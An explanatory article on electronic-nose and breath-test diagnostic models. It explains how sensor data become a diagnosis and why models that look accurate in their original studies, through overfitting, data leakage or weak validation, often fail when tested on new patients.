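# Why machine diagnostics that looked accurate fail on new patients: breath tests, electronic noses and the assurance of AI before deployment

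## How an electronic nose turns breath into a diagnosis, and how its accuracy is measured

A model that diagnoses disease from exhaled breath can be accurate in one study and wrong about most people in the next. A breath test for mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos, was 87% accurate in the data behind it but only 41% accurate on new people (Janssens, Schillebeeckx and colleagues, 2022, *External Validation of a Breath-Based Prediction Model for Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma*). Figures near 90% are common in this field. Scheepers, Al-Difaie and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of Electronic Noses in Cancer Diagnoses Using Exhaled Breath*, pooled 52 cancer studies and found that the tests caught 90% of the patients with cancer and correctly cleared 87% of the people without it, though most were small feasibility studies.

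Breath tests are based on volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based chemicals that evaporate easily and occur in traces in exhaled air. Some of these pass from the blood into the air in the lungs. The liver produces acetone, a well-understood example, when the body burns fat, and the lungs clear it. A disease that alters the body's chemistry might therefore alter the mixture in the breath, but so do many other things. *Real-Time Breath Diagnostics* (Thavasi, Choradia and colleagues, 2026) lists the airways, gut bacteria, recent meals, cigarette smoke and the air of the room, which people inhale and then breathe out again.

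An electronic nose is a set of partly selective gas sensors with software that classifies their combined response. *Gas Recognition in E-Nose Systems* (Pardo and Fernández, 2026) stresses that an electronic nose's performance depends on every stage from sample handling to the final statistics, not just on the sensors or the choice of algorithm.

### From one breath to an answer

*Diagnostic performance of eNose technology in detecting colorectal cancer recurrence* (Schoenaker, van Westreenen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a portable Dutch device, the Aeonose, could tell from the breath of 406 people who had had surgery for colorectal cancer whether the cancer had come back.

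Each patient put on a nose clip and breathed through a mouthpiece for five minutes. Carbon filters cleaned the incoming air to keep the room's own VOCs out of the measurement. *Pilot Study*, a report on gastric cancer detection with the same device, gives the timing as two minutes to flush the lungs, three minutes of measurement, and several minutes for the device to recover and clear itself. Other devices collect breath differently. *Prospective Detection of Early Lung Cancer in Patients With COPD* (de Vries, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) used the SpiroNose on people with chronic lung disease. This device measures one slow exhalation after a five-second breath hold, while a duplicate set of sensors samples the room air so that software can correct for it.

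Inside the Aeonose, breath flows over three small heated metal-oxide sensors. *Metal Oxide Nanostructures and Their Gas Sensing Properties*, a review, gives the usual explanation for tin dioxide, though it notes that the exact mechanism is still controversial. In ordinary air, oxygen settles on the oxide's surface and captures electrons from the material underneath, which then conducts electricity poorly. When a reducing gas arrives (one that gives up electrons easily, as many VOCs do), the captured electrons return to the oxide, and the device records the resulting rise in conductivity.

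This reaction is not specific to one compound. The SpiroNose sensors, mostly tin dioxide, respond to ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, butane, methane, ethanol and solvent vapours, according to *Exhaled Metabolite Patterns to Identify Recent Asthma Exacerbations*. Breath is also humid, and water on the oxide surface lowers a sensor's sensitivity, according to *Road Map of Semiconductor Metal-Oxide-Based Sensors*. Designers compensate for the poor selectivity by combining different sensors and varying their temperature. The Aeonose cycles its sensors between 260 and 320 °C. Because the reactions depend on temperature as well as on the gas, each sensor produces a series of readings. The pattern of responses to one breath sample is called a breathprint. Other electronic noses use polymers instead of metal oxides. *The Role of a Polymer-Based E-Nose* describes one, the Cyranose 320, which has 32 polymer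 sensors that swell on contact with a gas, raising their electrical resistance.

One Aeonose test produces 64 × 36 conductivity values per sensor, or 6,912 for the three sensors. Software reduces these to a small set of features, the numbers that the classifier uses. Schoenaker and colleagues' system reduced them to 17 per patient using singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns along which breathprints differ and describes each breath by how much of each pattern it contains. De Vries and colleagues took two features from each sensor signal and used a closely related method to condense them into four, which kept 78% of the variation. Both methods keep the patterns that vary most, whatever the cause. If humidity differs greatly between patients, much of what the software keeps can reflect humidity, and the software can discard a faint trace of disease.

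A classifier then turns the features into a single score. Researchers fit it to breathprints from people whose diagnosis they already know. Schoenaker and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier and chose a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the 17 numbers. The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. In *The need for external validation in machine olfaction*, Marco writes the score for a person with features x as g(x), and the result is positive when g(x) is above the threshold and negative otherwise. In the colorectal study the threshold was −0.63.

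None of these steps identifies the compounds in the breath. Gas chromatography with mass spectrometry (GC-MS) can. A long column separates the compounds by how quickly they travel through it, then the spectrometer breaks up each one and measures the masses of the fragments, which chemists can compare with a library of known substances. *Electronic Nose as a Novel Method for Diagnosing Cancer* (Baldini, Billeci and colleagues, 2020) points out that GC-MS is slow and expensive and needs a laboratory. Ion mobility spectrometry lies between the two methods. Janssens and colleagues used it for the mesothelioma test, where a column and an electric field separated the VOCs into distinct peaks, but the peaks had labels such as P9 and P101 instead of chemical names. *Complementary Breath Profiling Using eNose and Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry* reports on an Australian hospital that used both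 an electronic nose and GC-MS on the same group of patients with lung nodules, with the aim of using the electronic nose for quick screening and GC-MS for chemical follow-up.

Knowing the compounds makes a model much easier to check. If the classifier relies on a cleaning solvent, a chemist can spot it in a list of names, whereas nobody could find it in 17 compressed numbers. But knowing the compounds doesn't prevent statistical error, because all these methods still end with a classifier and a threshold. The mesothelioma model failed even though its inputs were separate peaks.

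### More measurements than patients

The colorectal study had 6,912 readings for each breath and 406 patients, of whom 63 had a recurrence. Breath studies normally have far more readings per breath than patients, because a sensor produces thousands of readings at no extra cost, while each patient takes months to recruit and diagnose.

The imbalance matters because a feature can seem to work by chance. In a study of five ill and five well people, a yes-or-no feature decided by coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses. With a thousand such features, the chance that at least one matches them all is about 62%. A classifier that can combine features has far more ways to succeed by luck, and a linear model with as many adjustable weights as there are people in the study can generally reproduce any set of diagnoses, including made-up ones. Statisticians call this overfitting,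 which means that the model fits chance patterns in its data that do not recur in other people.

Compressing 6,912 numbers to 17 reduces the chance of accidental matches, but may not prevent overfitting. The part of the colorectal data used to build the model contained only 38 recurrences, and Schoenaker and colleagues concluded that the model had still overfitted. Extra breaths from the same people don't solve the problem either because, as Marco warns, repeated samples make a data set look bigger without adding independent cases. Schoenaker's team collected 944 breath tests and rightly analysed only one per patient.

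### Counting right and wrong answers

Schoenaker and colleagues set aside 99 of their 406 patients, chosen at random, to test the finished model. The results fit into four cells.

| | Cancer had returned | Cancer had not returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive breath test | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Negative breath test | 12 | 37 | 49 |
| Total | 25 | 74 | 99 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 13 of 25, or 52%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 37 of 74, or 50%. A doctor with a test result needs the predictive values, which are read along the table's rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (13 of 50, or 26%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (37 of 49, or 76%). Since 25 of the 99 patients had a recurrence, a positive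 test raised a patient's probability of recurrence from 25% to 26%. Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the group. *The accuracy of an electronic nose to diagnose tuberculosis* (Coronel Teixeira, Gómez and colleagues, 2023) describes a breath test in Paraguay that was right about only half the participants but had a positive predictive value of 83%, because 85% of them had tuberculosis.

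Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, was 50 of 99. It is a poor measure of a test when one group of patients is much larger than the other. A test that declared every patient free of cancer would have been correct for 74 of the 99.

The four counts depend on the threshold. When Schoenaker and colleagues lowered it to −0.70, sensitivity rose to 60% and accuracy fell to 49%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. With 25 recurrences and 74 other patients, there are 1,850 such pairs. The patient with the recurrence scores higher in about half of them if the test is useless, which gives an AUC of 0.5, and in all of them if the test is perfect, which gives an AUC of 1.0.

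The choice of measure can hide a failure. In the 307 patients used to build the colorectal model, the AUC was 0.90 but the accuracy was only 56%, because the threshold gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 52%. In the 99 test patients, the accuracy fell only slightly, to 51%, but the AUC fell to 0.51, which means the model could no longer tell the two groups apart.

Accuracy estimates are imprecise when few people are tested. A proportion p measured in n people has a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For a sensitivity of 0.52 in 25 patients, the standard error is 0.10, so the range is about 0.32 to 0.72. A sensitivity estimated from 25 diseased people is hardly precise enough to tell a mediocre test from a useless one, however many healthy controls took part.

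The counts also depend on how accurate the underlying diagnosis is. In the colorectal study, a team of specialists decided who had a recurrence, using at least one CT scan. Seven patients had a positive breath test while routine checks showed nothing, and their cancer returned later. The researchers counted them as false positives, which is correct if the test is meant to detect cancer that doctors can confirm at the time, but perhaps harsh if it is meant to detect cancer early.

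### Where the test data come from

A model nearly always does well on the data used to build it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect using the records of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the records had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on those same samples had AUCs that ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were, on average, far too high.

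Internal validation is meant to remove this optimism by testing the model on held-back parts of the same data set. In the usual method, cross-validation, researchers divide the people into k equal groups, commonly five or ten, build a model on all the groups but one, and test it on the group left out. They repeat this until each group has been left out once, then average the results. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which produced the 87% for mesothelioma, each group is a single person. Researchers have to redo every step of the model-building in each round, or the held-back people will have influenced the model being tested on them.

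External validation applies the finished model, including its threshold, unchanged to people recruited separately, at another time, in another place or both. Some studies use validation labels more loosely. De Vries and colleagues randomly divided 893 patients, two thirds for building the model and one third for testing it, and called the smaller part an "independent validation set". *Advancing accuracy in breath testing for lung cancer* describes a random split of 155 people into three parts and calls one the external validation set, on which the AUC was 0.96. Collins and colleagues call "independent" a misnomer for such data because the parts come from the same source.

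A test is better judged by how much could have changed since the model was built. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, gives the general principle that the more the test patients differ from the original ones, the stronger the test of whether the model will work elsewhere. Most breath-test studies fall into one of four grades of strength.

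**A random split** puts different patients in the training and test sets, but both sets share the same hospital, staff, room air, sensors and recruitment period, so any peculiarity of these helps the model equally in both. A random split can still expose plain overfitting, as it did in the colorectal study. But it is the least demanding test, and passing it gives little evidence that the model will work at another hospital.

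**Testing on later patients at the same hospital** shows whether a model stays accurate over time. Sensors drift, so their response to the same gas changes as they age. Marco therefore argues that all test samples must be collected after the samples used to build the model, as they will be in real use. Random splits and cross-validation break this condition because they let a model learn from breaths collected after the one it has to classify. *A Study of Diagnostic Accuracy Using a Chemical Sensor Array* built a lung cancer model from people enrolled in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on people enrolled in 2018, and accuracy fell slightly. Collins and colleagues object to setting aside a later period of a data set during development, because this wastes data that could have improved the model. They would build the model on all the data and then recruit new people to test it. This also satisfies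 Marco's condition, but it requires a second study. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, nevertheless rates testing on a later period alone as a weak form of validation.

Another hospital has different patients, different air and staff with different habits. *Cross-site validation of lung cancer diagnosis by electronic nose with deep learning* reports success across sites but describes fine-tuning, a partial refitting of the model, as crucial to that success. A hospital that planned to install the original model unchanged could not rely on this result, because the model tested had been adjusted to its new surroundings.

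Testing at **another hospital with another device** comes closest to what happens when a manufacturer sells a test. Two electronic noses of the same make are not interchangeable. Coronel Teixeira and colleagues note that even sensors cut from one wafer differ slightly in thickness and ageing, differences the Aeonose software tries to cancel by rescaling the data. Marco writes that replacing a single sensor can make a model obsolete, and challenges researchers to run their finished models on a second, nominally identical instrument.

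## What happened when breath tests were tried on new patients

For years, few studies tested an electronic nose on a second group of patients. In a 2015 comparison of statistical methods, Leopold and colleagues found 46 human studies published up to the end of 2014, of which only seven (15%) included an external validation. Sas, Cherecheș-Panța and colleagues still cited that figure in *Breath Prints for Diagnosing Asthma in Children* (2023), when they tested their own model on new children.

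Leopold's team requested the data from the seven studies and obtained four data sets. They ran the compression and classification methods used in published studies on each one. They then compared the AUC on the people in the training data, the AUC after leave-one-out cross-validation, and the AUC on the external group. Cross-validation lowered the AUC by 0.15, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.11 in data sets 1 to 4. Between cross-validation and the external group, the AUC fell by 0.23 in data set 1 and 0.09 in data set 3, but rose by 0.07 in data set 2 and 0.04 in data set 4.

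Two of the four models did no worse on new people than cross-validation had predicted. The average of the four external changes is only −0.05, but the cross-validated figure for data set 1 was off by 0.23, and nothing in the original data would have revealed this. The two rises don't mean that those models improved, because AUC varies more in small groups, and most of the seven studies compared people already known to be ill with chosen controls, so an external group can be easier to classify. Four data sets are also a small sample, and probably a favourable one, because they came from teams that had recruited a second group and were willing to share its data.

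Leopold's team could not recommend which statistical methods to use, as they had hoped, because no combination of methods gave consistent results between the internal and external tests. They concluded that estimating performance from a training set is not meaningful, even after internal validation, and recommended including an external group in every future project.

The drop at the first step can be far larger than in these four data sets. In the Australian study of lung nodules, *Complementary Breath Profiling Using eNose and Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry*, the GC-MS model's AUC fell from 0.97 on the data used to build it to 0.65 under leave-one-out cross-validation, which used only the study's own patients.

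### The mesothelioma test

The mesothelioma model came from a 2017 study of 52 patients and 100 controls with a history of asbestos exposure. Exposed controls were a sensible choice because they are the people a screening programme would test. The team used lasso regression, which penalises large weights and drops many inputs from the model by setting their weights to zero. They ran it once for each person, leaving that person out, and found 19 VOC peaks that it kept in at least 80% of the rounds.

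Janssens and colleagues fitted a final lasso model to those 19 peaks in the same 152 people, which kept 11 of them. Cross-validation gave an accuracy of 87%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The accuracy is slightly inflated, because data from all 152 people had already been used to choose the 19 peaks. But the 2017 study had reported an accuracy of 85% without this bias, so the bias probably explains little of what followed.

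Between October 2018 and November 2021 the team recruited 47 new patients, all untreated, and 76 new controls. They found the patients through Antwerp University Hospital, and the controls through two companies that had used asbestos until 1997 and an advertisement on the hospital's website. Participants did not eat, drink or smoke for two hours before the test. After each breath the researchers sampled the room air and subtracted its signal, peak by peak. They then applied the 11-peak model with its original threshold.

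The model was right about 25 of the 47 patients and 25 of the 76 controls, or 50 of 123 people (41%). Calling everyone healthy would have been right for 76 of them (62%). The model gave a positive result to 67% of the controls and only 53% of the patients, so a positive result lowered the probability of mesothelioma from 38% to 33%. That reversal could easily be chance in groups of this size, so the safest reading is that the score no longer carried any information about the disease. A misplaced threshold can't explain the result, because if the scores had still ranked patients above controls but all shifted upwards, the model would have flagged nearly all of the patients as well.

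Nobody knows why the model failed on the new patients. Janssens and colleagues found the two groups of participants similar in sex, weight, smoking status and amount smoked. The new patients were about three and a half years older, but only one of the 11 peaks was even weakly related to age. They did not pursue a difference between the control groups. Benign asbestos-related disease, such as thickened patches on the lining of the lung, appears 41 times among the 100 original controls and 11 times among the 76 new ones. Healthier controls should have made the task easier, though, unless the model had partly learned to recognise the mix of people in the original control group.

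The measurement had changed too. In this technique, an expert picks out the peaks by hand, and a different expert did so for the second group. Because of the pandemic, the team also had to put a viral filter in front of the instrument. They tested the filter with three breath samples taken through it and three taken without it, all from one healthy person, and found no significant effect. But with three pairs of samples, their statistical method can't produce a p-value below 0.25, so it could not have found an effect at the usual limit of 0.05. The filter material reportedly doesn't absorb VOCs, so the filter may well have made no difference, but the six samples aren't evidence either way.

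Janssens and colleagues say a large drop like this is typical of external validation, and argue that discarding a failed model wastes the first study's findings. They instead updated the model by rerunning the lasso on data from the 123 new people, with the 11 peaks as inputs. The lasso dropped seven peaks and gave new weights to the other four. The updated model had an accuracy of 73%, a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 62% and an AUC of 0.75.

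These figures come from leave-one-out cross-validation on the same 123 people whose data were used to fit the new weights. The 87% came from the same kind of evidence, so the new figures don't show that the updated model would work on new patients. The team also took the result as support for the four surviving peaks, but that support is weak because they did not check whether 11 other peaks from the same breaths would have done as well. They say the updated model needs its own external validation, ideally by another research group.

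### Other models that lost accuracy

A model with very few inputs can also lose accuracy on new patients, although overfitting is a more natural explanation when a model uses hundreds of peaks or thousands of sensor readings. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A combined screening study for evaluating the potential of exhaled acetone*, built a lung cancer model from three substances: acetone, isoprene and nitric oxide. They recruited 411 patients and 99 healthy controls at a cancer hospital in Tianjin and set aside a random third of them for internal validation, where the AUC was 0.83. At a general hospital in the same city, with 22 patients and 29 controls, the AUC was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.53 to 0.80.

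Accuracy fell from 79% at the cancer hospital to 67% at the general hospital, but comparing these figures is misleading. At the cancer hospital, 81% of participants had cancer, so diagnosing everyone with cancer would have been more accurate than using the model. At the general hospital, giving everyone the same diagnosis would have been at most 57% accurate, which is less than the model achieved. The model therefore looks better at the general hospital when its accuracy is compared with this baseline, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of ill people, was clearly worse there.

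One possible reason is that fasting differed between the groups at the cancer hospital, where about nine in ten controls had fasted before the test, against 37% of the patients. Fasting raises acetone, so the test could have been detecting who had fasted rather than who had cancer. At the general hospital nearly everyone in both groups had fasted, so fasting could have helped little in telling them apart. Wang and colleagues report that none of the three gases was significantly correlated with the participants' characteristics, which counts against this explanation. Alternatively, the cancers at the general hospital may have been harder to detect, since 82% were at stage I, against 33% at the cancer hospital.

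Sas and colleagues' asthma study is tiny, but it shows how the model with the best internal result can do worse on new patients. They built two models with the Cyranose 320, one from 11 children and the other from 12, with five controls in common. Cross-validated accuracy was 64% for the first model and 90% for the second. They then tested both on 17 new children at the same clinic, nine with asthma and eight without. The first model scored 64% again, and the second scored 58%. Those two scores differ by one child, and calling every child asthmatic would have scored 53%. Cross-validated accuracy from 12 children is so uncertain that the higher of two such figures is likely to have benefited more from chance.

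The largest failure was in a Dutch study of bowel cancer. In *Breath Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection*, van Riswijk, van Keulen and colleagues (2025) used the Aeonose on people who had tested positive for blood in the stool and were due for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Most people in this group turn out not to have cancer, so a second, better test would be useful. An earlier study by the same team, with 447 breath tests, had reported an AUC of 0.84. The team built on that study to make a new model, adding breath samples from more hospitals. They then applied the model, without changing it further, to separate patients, partly with devices that no earlier study had used.

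The AUC was 0.54, with a sensitivity of 39.5% and a specificity of 68.3%. Of the 3,469 people in the whole study, 5.0% had cancer. At that rate, a positive breath test would raise a person's probability of cancer from 5.0% to 6.2%, and a negative one would lower it to 4.5%. Only a quarter of the participants had a normal colonoscopy. Most of those without cancer had polyps of some kind, and people with polyps are much harder to tell from cancer patients than healthy volunteers are.

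Some patients gave a second breath sample, and the results agreed poorly with the first. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.22. More than three quarters of the variation therefore arose between tests of the same person, and a score that changes this much can't track a tumour that is present at both tests. However, patients gave the second sample just before their colonoscopy, after taking laxatives to empty the bowel, which may have altered their breath. Sas and colleagues repeated the test after five minutes and found a correlation of at least 0.8 in eight of ten children. Repeating the test so soon checks the sensors, but not whether a breathprint is stable from week to week.

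Schoenaker and colleagues, whose test for returning bowel cancer failed on a random quarter of their own patients, had also started with an encouraging pilot study, which reached 81% accuracy. They took part in van Riswijk's validation too. In both projects, the small early studies had better results than the later ones.

### Models that kept their accuracy

A model can also perform about as well on new patients as it did in training and still not be very useful. In *Exhaled breath profiling for diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome*, Bos, Schultz and Sterk (2014) tested ventilated patients in an Amsterdam intensive care unit for this condition, in which inflammation fills the lungs with fluid. The AUC was 0.72 in the training group, which had 40 patients with the syndrome and 66 controls, and 0.71 in patients the unit admitted later, 18 with the syndrome and 26 without. The team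 had connected two electronic noses of the same make to the breathing circuit, and the second gave an AUC of 0.73.

The accuracy estimated during development was only slightly inflated, if at all, because the researchers had repeatedly tested their model on held-back patients and accepted a modest figure. The later group is small, so the confidence interval for its AUC is wide, from 0.54 to 0.87. When they shuffled the diagnoses at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times, 27 runs gave a higher AUC than the real diagnoses did, so the signal is probably real.

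The study's result would be harder to achieve at the bedside, for two reasons. First, the controls did not include patients with pneumonia or with fluid in the lungs from heart failure, the conditions that doctors most often confuse with the syndrome. When the team compared the syndrome with these conditions, the AUC was 0.69 for pneumonia and 0.65 for heart failure. Second, the team corrected the sensors' drift by fitting a straight line through the readings from each recruitment period, which a hospital can do only after the period ends.

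The best evidence in favour of an electronic nose concerns lung cancer. *Lung cancer detection by electronic nose analysis of exhaled breath* (Buma, Muntinghe-Wagenaar and colleagues, 2025) tested the SpiroNose model that de Vries and colleagues had built for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that mostly affects smokers. *Abstract 205P*, an early conference report of the new study, gives the original model's AUC as 0.90. Between March 2019 and November 2023, Buma's team recruited 364 adults with suspected lung cancer at outpatient clinics on two Dutch sites. The participants without cancer were therefore patients whose doctors had a reason to suspect it, not healthy volunteers.

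Among the 116 participants with COPD, the group for which de Vries and colleagues had designed the model, the AUC was 0.92. Among all 364 participants, most of whom did not have COPD, it was 0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85. This was a success, because the model ranked new patients about as well as it had ranked the original ones and lost only some of its accuracy beyond its original population.

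The COPD result is less certain than it looks, because 98 of the 116 patients had cancer and only 18 did not. At a threshold that caught 95% of the cancers, the test correctly gave a negative result to 13 of those 18, a specificity of 72%. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true specificity could be from about 50% to 93%. Because cancer was so common in this group, 28% of the COPD patients who tested negative had it. In the full group, the specificity at the same sensitivity was 51%, and 12% of those who tested negative had cancer.

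Buma and colleagues also built a new model for the broader population, using data from some of their participants, and tested it on another 121. It had an AUC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 63%. These results are encouraging, but the test patients came from the same study. The new model has not yet been tested on patients from a separate study, a test the original model passed.

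These results do not show that the test would work for screening. If one person in a hundred had lung cancer, about 98% of the test's positive results would be false, even if its sensitivity stayed at 95% and its specificity at 51%. In *Can we smell lung cancer through a simple breath test*, a news item from Radboudumc, the university hospital in Nijmegen, the researchers say future studies could examine screening and whether the test improves routine diagnosis.

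Breathomix, the company behind the SpiroNose, was involved in this work. Rianne de Vries, who led the original study, is also an author of the validation. *eNose analysis for early immunotherapy response monitoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, an earlier paper by Buma, Muller and colleagues, lists her at both Breathomix and Amsterdam University Medical Center. The company's involvement is a reason to want the study repeated by people with no stake in the device, but not to dismiss the result, which hospital researchers obtained on patients recruited in advance. Makers also take part in studies where their devices perform poorly. The eNose Company, which makes the Aeonose, trained the staff in Schoenaker's study, and the models were compared using its proprietary software.

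A second SpiroNose study, *International validation of electronic nose technology as a diagnostic tool* (Formsma, Van Der Sar and colleagues, 2026), tested the method across countries in 587 patients with lung scarring at five specialist centres. Such scarring has many causes, which need different treatments, and finding the cause can require an invasive procedure. The researchers trained models on patients from some centres and tested the models on patients from the others. When they compared each subtype with all the rest, the AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 in training and from 0.75 to 0.95 at the other centres. When they compared the six subtypes among themselves, the AUCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.98 in training and from 0.83 to 0.93 at the other centres.

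The device recognised some subtypes as well at a new centre as at the old ones, but its figure for at least one fell well below the lowest in training, so a clinic would need to know which subtypes it could trust the device with. All the patients already had a diagnosis. According to the trial's registration, Erasmus Medical Center's *Exhaled Breath Analysis Using eNose Technology as a Biomarker*, half were to be newly diagnosed and half existing patients. Newly diagnosed patients are the fairer test, because existing patients may be taking drugs that differ between subtypes and might leave traces in the breath. The registration lists Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, not Breathomix, as the sponsor.

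A breath test that used a mass spectrometer instead of an electronic nose has also succeeded on new patients. *Volatile organic compounds in exhaled breath*, a review of breath tests for cancer, describes a breast cancer model by Liu and colleagues based on ten VOCs. Its AUC was 0.96 in internal validation and 0.97 in a further 249 patients and 1,545 controls from three hospitals. But its sensitivity in that second group was 60%, so the test missed about 100 of the 249 cancers. Its accuracy was still 92% because 86% of the participants were healthy. The model ranked people very well, but its threshold was too strict for a test meant to find cancer. When the team added known risk factors to the model, the AUC fell to 0.94 but the sensitivity rose to 89%, with a specificity of 88%.

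Even a good external validation does not guarantee that a test will work in later use. The Dutch COVID-19 breath test passed its validation study and then failed in practice.

### The results side by side

The table is ordered roughly from the least to the most demanding test. It leaves out the two-hospital study from Taiwan, in which the model was partly refitted at the second site.

| Test | Original data | New people | What separated the new people from the old | Ill / not ill in the test |
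|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning bowel cancer (Schoenaker and colleagues) | AUC 0.90 (training) | AUC 0.51 | Random split, same hospital | 25 / 74 |
| Asthma in children (Sas and colleagues) | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 58% | New children, same clinic | 9 / 8 |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome (Bos and colleagues) | AUC 0.72 (training) | AUC 0.71 | Later period, same unit | 18 / 26 |
| Mesothelioma (Janssens and colleagues) | Accuracy 87% | Accuracy 41% | Later years, new peak analyst, added filter | 47 / 76 |
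| Lung cancer, three gases (Wang and colleagues) | AUC 0.83 | AUC 0.68 | Later period, another hospital | 22 / 29 |
| Bowel cancer (van Riswijk and colleagues) | AUC 0.84 (earlier model) | AUC 0.54 | Separate patients, several hospitals, some new devices | 5% ill in the whole study |
| Lung cancer in COPD (Buma and colleagues) | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.92 | Separate study, two sites | 98 / 18 |
| Lung cancer, all suspected cases (Buma and colleagues) | AUC 0.90 (COPD only) | AUC 0.80 | Separate study, two sites, broader population | 216 / 148 |
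| Breast cancer (Liu, in *Volatile organic compounds in exhaled breath*) | AUC 0.96 | AUC 0.97 | Additional group from three hospitals | 249 / 1,545 |
| Type of lung scarring (Formsma and colleagues) | AUC 0.88–0.92 (training) | AUC 0.75–0.95 | Other centres | 587 ill in total, all centres |

The worst results are not at the bottom of the table. Schoenaker's model failed on a random split of its own patients, so there was no need for a harder test. The passes by Buma's and Formsma's models are stronger evidence than a pass on a random split would be.

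The two successful electronic-nose projects both used the SpiroNose on lung diseases, with several hundred patients each. The two large failures used a different device on bowel cancer. The SpiroNose, which corrects for room air, may be the better instrument, or lung disease may leave a stronger trace in the breath than bowel disease. These studies can't separate the two explanations, because nobody in them ran both devices on the same patients. The table also isn't a fair sample of breath tests in general. It contains only models that somebody tested again and published, and a team or company with a disappointing result has less reason to publish it.

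### What a pooled accuracy can tell

The failures seem inconsistent with reviews that combine many studies and report accuracy near 90%. *Accuracy of the Electronic Nose Breath Tests in Clinical Application* (Yang, Chen and Tsai, 2021) pooled 44 publications with 5,728 participants, covering diseases from asthma to Parkinson's. The pooled sensitivity was 90.0%, the specificity 88.4% and the AUC 0.93.

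Yang and colleagues' method explains much of this. When a study reported several algorithms, they used the best result. When it had several comparison groups, they compared ill people only with healthy ones and left out those with other conditions. Their table marks only four of the 44 results as coming from a test set. They say that the review includes no externally validated studies and that the pooled figures "cannot be generalized to other populations", but they also write that the evidence shows high accuracy "in actual patients".

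Pooling studies reduces their random error but not an error they all share. Suppose a test is 70% accurate and every team overstates this by 20 points because it tests on its own data. The average of 44 such studies will be close to 90%, and adding more studies will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The pooled specificity here has a narrow confidence interval, 87.1% to 89.5%, but that interval describes how well researchers could separate groups in their own data.

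Yang and colleagues checked for bias. When they removed 14 studies whose tests made almost no errors, a third of the total, sensitivity fell to 83% and specificity to 82%. When they kept only the 27 studies that a standard checklist rated at low risk of bias, both figures rose slightly. The checklist covers how researchers selected patients, carried out the breath test, established the true diagnosis and followed patients through the study. A study can do well on all four without testing its model on a second group of people.

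Their table lists a 2021 study of lung scarring and related diseases with a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, for 322 patients against 48 controls. Formsma and colleagues, who share an author with that study, later asked a different and harder question, which type of scarring a patient had, and tested the answer at other centres. Their AUCs of 0.75 to 0.95 are a better guide to what a specialist could expect.

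The comparison is more direct for bowel cancer. *Diagnostic performance of volatile organic compounds analysis and electronic noses*, a 2024 review, pooled ten sets of breath results and found a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 91%. Suppose a hospital used these figures to plan breath tests for 1,000 people with blood in the stool, 50 of whom have cancer. It would expect to find 41 of the cancers, with 88 false alarms. With the sensitivity and specificity that van Riswijk and colleagues measured in such people, it would find 20, with about 300 false alarms.

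## Leakage and overfitting: how test data get into the model

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data and so does badly on other people. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or influences the choices researchers make while building it. The test then no longer measures how accurate the model would be on people outside the study.

Schoenaker and colleagues' model for recurrent bowel cancer had overfitted, but their test of it was sound. The model's AUC was 0.90 in the training data and only 0.51 in the 99 patients the team had set aside. If information about those patients had leaked into the model, the test AUC might have been high enough for the team to report that the model worked.

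### Choosing features on all the data

Researchers with thousands of readings per breath often begin by picking the readings that differ most between ill and well people. If they use everyone's data for this and then cross-validate only the classifier, the data held back for testing in each round have already influenced which readings were picked.

A standard simulation shows how misleading this can be. It has 50 samples, half in each of two classes, and 5,000 features that are random numbers unrelated to the class. No classifier can beat guessing on new samples, so the true error rate is 50%. The analyst measures how strongly each feature correlates with the class across all 50 samples and keeps the top 100. The analyst then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the class of the most similar training sample. Over 50 runs, the average cross-validated error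 is 3%.

With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class typically differs from zero by about 0.14, and the strongest 100 out of 5,000 reach roughly 0.3 or more by chance. These chance correlations also appear in the samples that cross-validation later holds back. In a random ten of the 50 samples, the chosen features still correlate with the class at about 0.28 on average, when the figure should be about zero. Each feature separates the classes only slightly, but the classifier combines 100 of them, which is enough to put nearly every held-back sample closest to another sample of its own class.

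The remedy is to choose the features again in every round, using only the training samples. The average correlation in the held-back samples then falls to about zero. In a second simulation, with 20 samples and 500 random features, cross-validation gives the right average error, about 50%, when the analyst refits everything in each round. The error still varies a lot from run to run, so a small breath study can overstate its accuracy by chance even when its method is sound.

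Janssens and colleagues made a milder form of the same mistake in the mesothelioma study. They cross-validated their model on the same people whose data they had used to choose its 19 starting peaks. This seems to have added only about two percentage points to the accuracy. The peaks probably did differ between patients and controls in the original data, for whatever reason, so the selection did not depend on luck alone.

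The correct order of steps is:

1. Divide the people into groups, keeping all the samples from one person together.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Using only the other groups, calculate any scaling, choose the features and the classifier's settings, fit the classifier and fix the threshold.
4. Apply the result unchanged to the group set aside, and count the errors.
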